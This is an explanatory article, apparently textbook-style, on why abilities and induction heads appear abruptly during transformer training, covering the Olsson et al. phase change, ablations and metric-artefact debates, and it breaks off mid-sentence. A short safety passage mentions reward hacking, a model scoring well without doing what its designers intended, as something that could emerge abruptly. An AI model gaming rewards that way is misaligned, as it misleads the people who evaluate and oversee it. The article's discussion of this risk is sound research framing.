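# Sudden changes during neural network training, and why attention heads form abruptly

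## Training, attention and what counts as a sudden change

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Most of a network's abilities improve gradually during training, but sometimes a network shows almost no sign of an ability for a long time and then gains it within a small part of the training run, along with the internal structure that produces it. Researchers have studied this most closely in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The best-known case is the induction head, a component that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

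### How training works

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training text already contains the right answer. The loss on a single prediction is

$$\ell = -\ln p(\text{the token that actually comes next}),$$

and its unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 11.1. Published loss curves show an average over a great many predictions, so a large gain on a few tokens can vanish in them: if one token in a hundred improves by 2 nats, the average falls by only 0.02.

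Gradient descent lowers the average loss $L$ by repeating one small correction. Write $\theta_n$ for all the weights after $n$ steps. Then

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_n).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Each step uses a fresh batch of text. Most transformer training uses Adam, a variant that rescales each weight's correction by the recent size of its gradient. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a common choice in small experiments, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.0001 per step. Because each step changes the weights so little, any change that looks abrupt must come from many small steps.

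A training run contains many steps. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, trained their base models for 100,000 steps over about 12 hours. To find out afterwards when something happened, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. The spacing of the checkpoints limits what they can see. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, saved 200 checkpoints for each of their small models, one every 50 steps. For their largest models they had only 14 or 15, mostly at doubling intervals, and they acknowledge that this makes the shape of the curves harder to judge. If there are checkpoints at steps 2,048 and 4,096 but none between them, a change that took 100 steps within that gap looks the same as one that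 took 2,000.

A number called the seed fixes a training run's random choices, such as its initial weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights and may reach the same ability at different times. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all models on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so their runs give little idea of how much the timing depends on chance.

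### Inside a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the small models of Olsson and colleagues). This vector starts off the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention comes first, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

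$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

This description leaves out some rescaling that most models do. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and those scores become the probabilities for the next token.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the output of an early layer stays available to later ones unless some layer cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel for this reason. It lets components in different layers form a circuit, a set of parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The paper also considers a transformer with no layers. This model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but its predictions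 can't depend on any token before the current one, because only attention carries information between positions.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of the query at position $t$ with the key at position $s$ is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head converts these products into attention weights with the softmax function:

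$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad s \le t,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights at each position are positive and add up to one, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, treats each row of $A$ as a probability distribution over the tokens available. The sum stops at $t$ because a mask gives later tokens zero weight. Without it the model could simply copy the answer. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, $\sum_s A_{t,s} v_s$, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream.

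Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations have two separate parts. Queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information moves and in what form. A head is useful only if training gets both parts right.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ matters at the start of training. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients extremely small. With the division, a newly initialized head is much less likely to put nearly all its weight on one arbitrary token.

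### Four tokens, worked through

Suppose the text so far is "Paris lies wholly in", with each word a single token, and the model has to predict "France". At the position of "in", a head should fetch information from "Paris". Let $d_k$ be 64, as in the original transformer, so the divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 8.

Early in training the four dot products might be 0.8, 0, −0.8 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0, whose exponentials are 1.105, 1, 0.905 and 1. These add up to 4.010, so the attention weights are 0.276, 0.249, 0.226 and 0.249. Because the weights are nearly uniform, the head's output is almost the plain average of the four values, and "Paris" supplies about a quarter of it.

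Later the dot products might be 32, 0, 0 and 0. The scores are then 4, 0, 0 and 0, and their exponentials are 54.6, 1, 1 and 1. This gives "Paris" a weight of 0.948 and each of the other tokens about 0.017. Researchers call this pattern sparse because nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens.

An example with only four tokens understates how hard it is for a head to put most of its attention on one relevant token. The table shows the weight on that token as its score rises and every other score stays at zero, among 4 tokens and among 512.

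| Score of the relevant token | Its weight among 4 tokens | Its weight among 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.097 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.441 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.854 |

A score of 4 puts most of the attention weight on the relevant token in the short text, but in the longer one it leaves more than 90% of the weight on irrelevant tokens.

### What counts as a phase change

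A phase change is a large change in a model's behaviour or internal structure within a short stretch of training. This use of the term goes back to Olsson and colleagues, who saw the loss curve and the attention heads change in the same window and tentatively compared the event to ice melting. No fixed threshold defines "short". Their window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which was 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. At about a million tokens per step, the window began after more than 2,000 steps.

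Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a toy arithmetic task. Given 16 numbers, the model has to copy the first and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that 3, 9, 12 becomes 3, 12, 4. The loss hardly fell for a stretch of training, called a plateau, and then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the model had already learned to copy the first number but got most of the sums wrong. The attention pattern had no readable structure before the drop, and afterwards each output position attended only to the one or two inputs it needed.

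The inside of the model changed less abruptly than that description suggests. Gopalani and Hu also tracked the share of total attention that fell on the correct positions. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss fell, and it climbed noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. A quantity like this, which changes while the main score is still flat, is called a progress measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the general point that a model's behaviour and internals need not change at the same time or equally sharply. Some researchers go further and ask whether the suddenness is partly due to how it is measured.

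Two related ideas are easy to confuse with a phase change, and inconsistent terminology in the literature adds to the confusion. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists "phase change" among several labels that different authors use for sudden improvement.

Emergence with scale is different from a phase change during training. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. This definition compares different models, usually after training, whereas a phase change happens to one model over time. Either can occur without the other. Olsson and colleagues found their phase change in models of every size they trained, provided they had more than one layer, so it did not require a large model. An ability that only large models have might still develop gradually during training.

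The other is the phase transition of statistical physics. At normal pressure, ice is the favoured state of water below 0 °C and liquid is the favoured state above it, and properties such as density change abruptly at that point even though the temperature varies smoothly. The definition concerns which state is favoured at each temperature, not how quickly a particular block of ice melts. A training curve shows change over time in a system that may be far from settled, so a steep drop in the loss does not by itself show a phase transition. Many authors still use the term loosely. Wei and colleagues apply it to changes with scale, and Barez and colleagues to qualitative shifts of any sort, without assuming a discontinuity.

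### Why the timing matters for safety

One practical reason to study the phase change closely, according to Olsson and colleagues, is that "undesired or dangerous behavior could emerge abruptly" in the same way. Their example is reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended. They add that discontinuous change from one model scale to the next makes it harder for researchers and society to prepare. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues also treat the unpredictability of new abilities as a safety problem in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025).

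Barez and colleagues point out that if a small amount of further training can bring a new capability, a clean result on an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the final model. Progress measures might give earlier warning, but so far nearly all the evidence for them is retrospective. Researchers work out the finished mechanism first and then look for its beginnings in old checkpoints. To forecast a change during a live run, they would need to know what to measure before the mechanism exists, which is one reason to look for an explanation of sudden changes as well as collecting examples.

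### The question in three parts

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, and the attention pattern is a smooth function of the weights. So why does a head's pattern stay nearly uniform for thousands of steps and then sharpen quickly?

The softmax could be part of the explanation. In the 512-token column of the table, a score that rose at a steady rate would still give a weight that stays low, climbs and levels off. But the softmax is unlikely to be the full explanation. Gopalani and Hu ran their main experiments with linear attention, which drops the softmax, to rule out the softmax's vanishing gradients as a cause, and they still saw the plateau and the sudden drop.

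A smooth process can produce a curve that looks sharp. Let $x$ be the completed fraction of some change, and suppose it grows according to $\dot{x} = r\,x(1-x)$, so that progress speeds up further progress until little remains. With $r = 1$ and a starting value of one in a thousand, $x$ takes 4.7 units of time to reach 10% and another 4.4 to go from 10% to 90%. Starting from one in a million, it takes 11.6 units to reach 10%, but still only 4.4 to go from there to 90%. A lower starting value therefore lengthens the first period without changing the second, while a larger $r$ shortens both. The equation is only an illustration. To explain why attention heads form abruptly, one has to identify what in a transformer makes the starting value so low and what, if anything, makes progress speed up further progress.

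Explaining a sudden change involves three questions. The first is why there is a wait. Zucchet and colleagues point to the fact that attention starts out uniform. When the right prediction depends on a few tokens out of many, those tokens at first contribute very little to the output, so early progress is slow. The second is why the change is fast once it begins. The slow start doesn't explain this, since learning could in principle stay slow throughout. The third is why the change happens early in one run and late in another. The training data, the size of the model and the random seed are all candidates.

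Evidence on one of these may do little to explain the others. If a change to the training data makes the jump happen a thousand steps earlier, researchers have learned something about its timing and probably about the wait before it, but they may have learned nothing about why it is steep.

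## The induction head and the bump in the loss curve

An induction head raises the predicted probability of token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues first worked out this circuit in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Olsson and colleagues then tracked how it formed during the training of 34 models and found the phase change that later theories try to explain.

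### The circuit on a repeated name

Suppose the text so far is "The Dursleys waved. The Durs", and "Dursleys" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". The last token is "urs", and the correct next token is "leys".

In the first layer, the previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on the position just before the current one. Write $e(x)$ for the vector that represents token $x$, and $P$ for the head's value and output matrices combined. Leaving all other heads aside, the residual stream at position $s$ after this layer is

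$$h_s = e(x_s) + P\,e(x_{s-1}).$$

The stream at the first "leys" now holds both the token and the information that "urs" came before it. $P$ writes the copied information in different directions from the token's own vector, so later heads can read each separately.

The induction head sits in the second layer. Its query at the final "urs" carries the current token, while its keys carry the tokens that the previous-token head copied in. The attention score between position $t$ and an earlier position $s$ is therefore roughly

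$$\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}} \approx e(x_t)^\top W\, e(x_{s-1}),$$

where $W$ combines the query and key matrices with $P$. If $W$ is close to a positive multiple of the identity matrix, and different tokens have nearly perpendicular vectors, the score is large when $x_{s-1}$ is the same token as $x_t$ and near zero otherwise. The table gives the induction head's attention from the final "urs" when a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0.

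| Position | Token | Copied in from the position before | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | nothing | 0.002 |
| 2 | D | The | 0.002 |
| 3 | urs | D | 0.002 |
| 4 | leys | urs | 0.981 |
| 5 | waved | leys | 0.002 |
| 6 | . | waved | 0.002 |
| 7 | The | . | 0.002 |
| 8 | D | The | 0.002 |
| 9 | urs | D | 0.002 |

Position 4 gets almost all the attention because it is the only position with "urs" before it. The head's value and output matrices then turn the vector for "leys" into a higher score for "leys" in the model's prediction. The key and the value come from different parts of the same stream, so the attention pattern depends only on the preceding token, while the output depends only on "leys" itself.

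The circuit works whichever tokens are involved, even on pairs that never occurred together in the training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by what it does on random text. They generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and check two properties. The first is prefix matching, which means the head attends to the token that followed the current token last time. The second is copying, which means the head raises the probability of the token it attends to. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that falls on the correct earlier token. Scores fall along a continuum, but a clear subset of heads scores far above chance.

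Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of how well this description fits real heads in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. In two-layer attention-only models, he and his colleagues replaced a head's actual attention scores with idealized ones and measured how much of the head's reduction in loss remained. Exact attention to the previous position recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unaccounted for.

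Some models also produce the same behaviour using a different mechanism, which relies on token positions. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that adds position information to the residual stream. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

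In a one-layer model, each query and key is computed from a single token. The attention score between the final "urs" and the first "leys" can therefore depend on those two tokens and the distance between them, but not on what came before "leys". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 paper that trains a two-layer model on a synthetic version of the task, likewise explains that two layers are needed because the two positions share no information at first.

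A single head could attend from the final "urs" to the earlier "urs", since the two match. But the value at that position is "urs", and the model needs to predict the token after it. A one-layer model could also learn from its training data that "leys" tends to follow "urs", but that wouldn't help with names that weren't in the training data.

### One window, several changes

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads account for in-context learning in general, meaning any use of earlier input to improve predictions without changing the weights. They trained small models with one to six layers, some with MLPs and some with attention only, on about 10 billion tokens of web text, books and code. They also analysed six of Anthropic's full-scale models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters (weights).

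Their measure, the in-context learning score, compares predictions late and early in a text. With $\bar\ell_i$ for the average loss on the $i$-th token over 10,000 text excerpts of 512 tokens each,

$$S = \bar\ell_{50} - \bar\ell_{500}.$$

The paper's formal definition has the opposite sign, but with the sign used here, a larger number means more in-context learning. The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens is somewhat arbitrary. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify the language and the type of document, so the score mostly leaves out the easy early gain from doing so.

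In every model with more than one layer, $S$ was below 0.15 nats before the window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and about 0.4 nats from the end of the window through the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average, while a gap of 0.15 nats corresponds to a factor of 1.16. Before the change, predictions largely stopped improving around the 50th token of a text, but afterwards they kept improving past that point. The one-layer models never gained much in-context learning.

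Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, again in all models except those with one layer. The average loss curve, which normally keeps getting flatter, briefly steepened here before flattening again, leaving a small bump. Olsson and colleagues found no other place in training where this happened. In the small models, the bump is also where the loss first diverges from that of a one-layer model.

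Text repeats itself often enough for copying to have a visible effect on the average loss. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens that a model could predict by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair in the same context. These made up 31.7% of tokens in the Pile, a public training dataset. If the loss on those tokens fell by an average of half a nat, the overall loss would fall by 0.16 nats. The real gain is harder to estimate, since many repeated pairs are common phrases that a model predicts well without copying.

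The average loss doesn't show which predictions changed, so Olsson and colleagues also picked one token from each of the 10,000 excerpts and recorded every checkpoint's loss on it. This gave them a list of 10,000 numbers for each checkpoint. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists differ most, to draw each training run as a path in two dimensions. A bend in the path means the model has started to improve on different tokens from before. The paths of the deeper models turned sharply within the window, but the one-layer model's path did not.

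Induction heads would explain how the model's predictions for individual tokens in the opening of *Harry Potter* changed during the phase change. The model got much better at predicting the "leys" in later mentions of "The Dursleys". It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and copying gave the wrong answer. An induction head should produce this kind of error, though this is a single passage chosen for illustration.

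Olsson and colleagues elsewhere give the window for the small models as 1 to 3 billion tokens. These models' learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which might have influenced the timing. The rising learning rate can't be a sufficient cause of the phase change, though, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change. The full-scale models' checkpoints are widely spaced, with at most one between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so they show a clear difference between before and after but not how steep the change was.

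Even in the small models, two changes that happen together need not cause each other. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that both happen because the model is first learning to use the output of one layer in another. This would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that also improve in-context learning.

### The smeared-key experiment

To get past correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. An induction head needs keys that contain the preceding token. Normally the previous-token head supplies that information, so they built the supply into attention itself. Each head $h$ received one extra trainable number $\alpha^h$, and a mixture of two neighbouring keys replaced the ordinary key at position $j$:

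$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h .$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes $\alpha^h$ into the range from 0 to 1. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 1 the head is ordinary, and when it is 0 each key comes entirely from the previous position. The first token in a text keeps its own key. In the Dursley example, the key at the first "leys" would contain some of the key for "urs", so a single layer can match the final "urs" to that position. The head still copies "leys" because the values are not smeared.

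If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, which an ordinary one-layer model never does. Deeper models might go through it earlier, because their induction heads no longer require a previous-token head to form first. If induction heads are only one of several contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

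The one-layer model with smeared keys did go through the phase change and gained in-context learning. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than an otherwise identical model without them. Olsson and colleagues state this second result for "two-layer and larger models", but the only smeared-key models they present have one or two layers.

Barez and colleagues single out this experiment because it intervenes on how the circuit forms. Removing a head from a finished model can show that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the ability appeared because the head formed. The one-layer result also weighs against the idea that, in small models, a shared cause produces both induction heads and in-context learning. A one-layer model has no earlier attention layer, yet it gained in-context learning once its keys included information from the preceding token.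 In a larger model, other mechanisms that combine layers could still contribute to it.

The smeared-key model still went through a phase change, even though it needs no separate previous-token head. The need to build one head before another can therefore explain some of the wait, but it can't be the only source of the abruptness. In this model, matching and copying still have to develop together within a single head.

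### Removing heads from trained models

The strongest causal evidence comes from ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what the model loses. Olsson and colleagues removed the heads of their small models one at a time, at every checkpoint, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. They ran each model twice on the same text, first saving every attention pattern, then setting one head's output to zero and forcing all other heads to use the saved patterns.

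The previous-token head contributes by shaping the induction head's attention pattern. This method holds that pattern fixed, so the induction head still attends to the right place when the previous-token head is removed. The test therefore measures what each head passes on directly, and assigns little importance to heads that only affect where other heads attend.

In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning at every stage from the start of the phase change to the end of training. It also roughly reversed the shift in per-token losses that the phase change had produced. Oddly, removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. This is probably because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or by copying earlier text, so copying contributes more when the general knowledge is damaged.

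Ablation is easiest to interpret in attention-only models, where the output is close to a sum of contributions from separate heads. MLPs can combine the outputs of several heads, so removing one head may disrupt an MLP that had little to do with that head's function, or may have no effect because another head supplies enough of the same information. Olsson and colleagues therefore call the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLPs. They did not run ablations on the full-scale models because it would have been too expensive.

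### Extending the claim to large models

The evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning is less direct in large models. Literal copying is a narrow skill, so Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads that do more. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, they found one that helps with translation. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, the head attends to the earlier version's equivalent of the next word, even where the word order differs. Another head handles invented lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It places about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also pass the test on repeated random tokens, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94.

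The mechanism makes such behaviour plausible. If a head compares vectors that represent meanings instead of exact tokens, the same matching rule finds similar items and continues by analogy. But the examples are hand-picked, and nobody had traced the circuit through a model with MLPs when the paper appeared.

In small models, knowledge of the circuit gives a separate reason to think induction heads cause the large improvement in in-context learning. In the two-layer attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the only other plausible source of in-context learning is a plain copying head, which repeats earlier tokens without matching what preceded them. One-layer models also have copying heads but never show the large improvement.

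The remaining argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Both go through the same changes at about the same time and by similar amounts, so the simplest assumption is that the same mechanism causes the changes in both. Olsson and colleagues raise the most serious alternative. Large models have many more heads, and above some size, other circuits that form during the same period could together matter more than induction heads do.

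They grade each line of evidence for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning as follows.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes coincide | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
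| Heads with abstract behaviour | None | None | Plausibility only |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Extrapolation from small models | None | None | Analogy only |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also makes a weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. It rates the evidence for this claim as strong and causal in small models, with or without MLP layers, and as medium in large ones.

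Later work mostly counts against the broad claim for large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 models and found that few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several solved examples of a task, depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, the in-context learning score depended more on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that removing induction heads does more harm later in the text.

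To test the link during training, Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model but left out the loss on every token that induction could predict. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences ended 66% below that of an ordinary model, and the usual phase change did not occur. It still learned few-shot tasks whose answers appear nowhere in the prompt, at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. Their main comparison uses one seed per condition. Together these results suggest that Olsson and colleagues' score mainly tracks copying. The phase change they observed is still real, but it looks less like the moment when a model acquires every kind of in-context learning.

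### What the study left unexplained

Olsson and colleagues list several observations they could not explain. The most puzzling is that the in-context learning score settles at about the same value in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Using positions other than the 50th and 500th tokens gives nearly the same result. Large models predict better throughout a text, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and after that every model improves by a similar amount. Reducing the loss by a further 0.4 nats is probably harder when it starts lower, so large models may be doing more to reach the same score. It is unclear why the extra difficulty and the extra ability should balance so closely.

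Measured against the logarithm of training tokens, the loss of small models falls more slowly than that of large models before the phase change and faster after it. A few heads also don't fit the general account. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head develops late in training, and removing it has an effect similar to reversing the phase change. Some full-scale models with more than 16 layers contain heads that match prefixes as induction heads do, but lower the probability of the token they attend to.

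Olsson and colleagues measured when induction heads form, and their experiments with smeared keys show that changing the architecture can shift the timing. But they ran no experiment to test why the heads, once they begin to form, do so within such a small part of training. They say the phase change must correspond to "some very large feature in the loss landscape", the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights. They also point to exact solutions for the training of simpler, linear networks as a promising lead, but they don't derive the shape of the transition from either.

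## Whether the suddenness is real or a product of measurement

Many reports of sudden learning are based on test scores, and the choice of score, time axis and checkpoints can make steady improvement look like a jump. Averaging can also make many abrupt changes look like steady improvement.

### How a gradual change can look sudden

Suppose a task has ten-token answers, and a grader accepts an answer only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. Let $p$ rise from 0.5 to 0.95, by 0.05 every 1,000 steps.

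| Step | Accuracy per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected passes on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| 4,000 | 0.70 | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.107 | 10.7 |
| 8,000 | 0.90 | 0.349 | 34.9 |
| 9,000 | 0.95 | 0.599 | 59.9 |

Accuracy per token, $p$, rises linearly, but exact-match accuracy, $p^{10}$, gains less than 3 percentage points in the first 4,000 steps and 49 points in the last 3,000. The slope of $p^{10}$ is $10p^9$, so the same small gain in $p$ raises exact-match accuracy over 300 times as much at $p = 0.95$ as at $p = 0.5$. A small test set makes the early part look even flatter. With 100 questions, the model will probably score zero at step 2,000, and a researcher could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

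A logarithmic time axis can create a plateau where there was none. For example, a loss that follows $e^{-t/1000}$ after $t$ steps falls fastest at the first step and more slowly ever after. A logarithmic axis spaces steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally, and the loss at those steps is 0.999, 0.990, 0.905, 0.368 and 0.00005. The plotted curve therefore looks like a long wait followed by a steep drop.

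Sparse checkpoints make both problems worse. If the table had only steps 0, 4,000 and 9,000, the exact-match score would seem to jump from 0.028 to 0.599.

### Emergence as a product of the metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used the first of these effects to challenge the claim that models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. The paper assumes for illustration that a model with $N$ parameters has a loss per token of $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative, so the loss falls smoothly with size. The probability of a correct token is then $p = \exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, and the probability of getting $L$ tokens right is about $p^L$. For long answers, this second probability stays near zero and then rises sharply as $N$ increases. The expected number of wrong tokens, roughly $L(1-p)$,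 falls smoothly over the same range.

They tested this explanation in three ways. In the first, they had four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump with size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

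"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified by hand appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

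Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced apparent emergence on purpose in image models. One family of networks learned to reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

These results show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump, and that it probably did in many published cases. They don't show that every jump has this cause, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their GPT-3 evidence also has few data points. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a real jump between the two could look like part of a smooth trend.

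The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises how Schaeffer and colleagues screened BIG-Bench for emergence. Their emergence score divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared change). If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total change is 85 points and the typical change is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below their threshold, even though most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump.

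### What carries over to training time

The argument about $p^L$ also applies when the horizontal axis is training steps, so a sudden rise in exact-match accuracy during training may be a product of the metric too. The rest of the evidence applies less easily, because Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models, and smooth trends across models reveal little about how any one model's loss fell during training. Changes during training are also easier to examine closely, because researchers can save many checkpoints from one run, whereas each new point on a curve against model size requires another model.

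*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeats the change of metric on intermediate checkpoints. On two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, it compares accuracy with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score. All three begin to improve once the model's overall loss falls below a certain value, so the threshold doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. But the paper plots performance against loss rather than time. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a change that is sharp relative to loss could still take up a large part of the run.

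The induction bump is better evidence that the suddenness is real, because it appears in the loss itself, which doesn't score partly correct predictions as zero. Olsson and colleagues point out that most abilities people care about, such as arithmetic, would be microscopic on the average loss curve, so a visible bump means that many predictions changed. The one-layer models trained without a bump, which makes it less likely that the bump comes from the way the curve was drawn.

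Two other studies look for sudden change with continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several quantities, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same moment. Agreement among measures makes it more likely that the change is real, but word length and vocabulary are so closely related that they hardly count as independent. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact match with the largest loss on any single token of the answer. This measure is continuous, but it is still high if even one token is badly wrong. On addition problems longer than those in training, models that differ only in their random seed still fall into separate clusters under this measure.

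A continuous measure can still make a gradual change look sudden. If the log-probability of a token rises steadily from $\ln 0.001$ to 0, the probability stays below 0.1 for the first two thirds of that time and then rises to 1 in the last third. The softmax has a similar effect on the prefix-matching score, which averages attention weights. A steep prefix-matching curve is therefore weaker evidence of suddenness than a steep drop in the loss.

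### How a smooth curve can hide sudden changes

A smooth loss curve is poor evidence that learning is gradual. For example, a model could learn 100 skills one after another over 10,000 steps, with each skill taking 100 steps to learn and lowering the average loss by 0.01 nats. One skill would always be improving rapidly, yet the average loss would fall in a straight line. The loss curve would look the same if all 100 skills improved slowly throughout the run.

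Averaging over seeds has the same effect. If ten runs each jump within 200 steps, but at different times between steps 2,000 and 6,000, their average rises over about 4,000 steps, even though no single run rises that slowly. When final results fall into clusters, as in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the average may even be a value that almost no run ends at.

Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that phase changes may happen throughout training. On this view, most circuits form abruptly, but each one improves such a small share of the predictions that the overall loss curve looks smooth. The induction bump would be unusual only because it is large enough to see in that curve.

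Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory that makes numerical predictions. Their quantization hypothesis has three parts. What a model learns consists of discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, which it either has or lacks. It learns the most useful quanta first. And the frequency with which predictions need the $k$-th quantum follows a power law,

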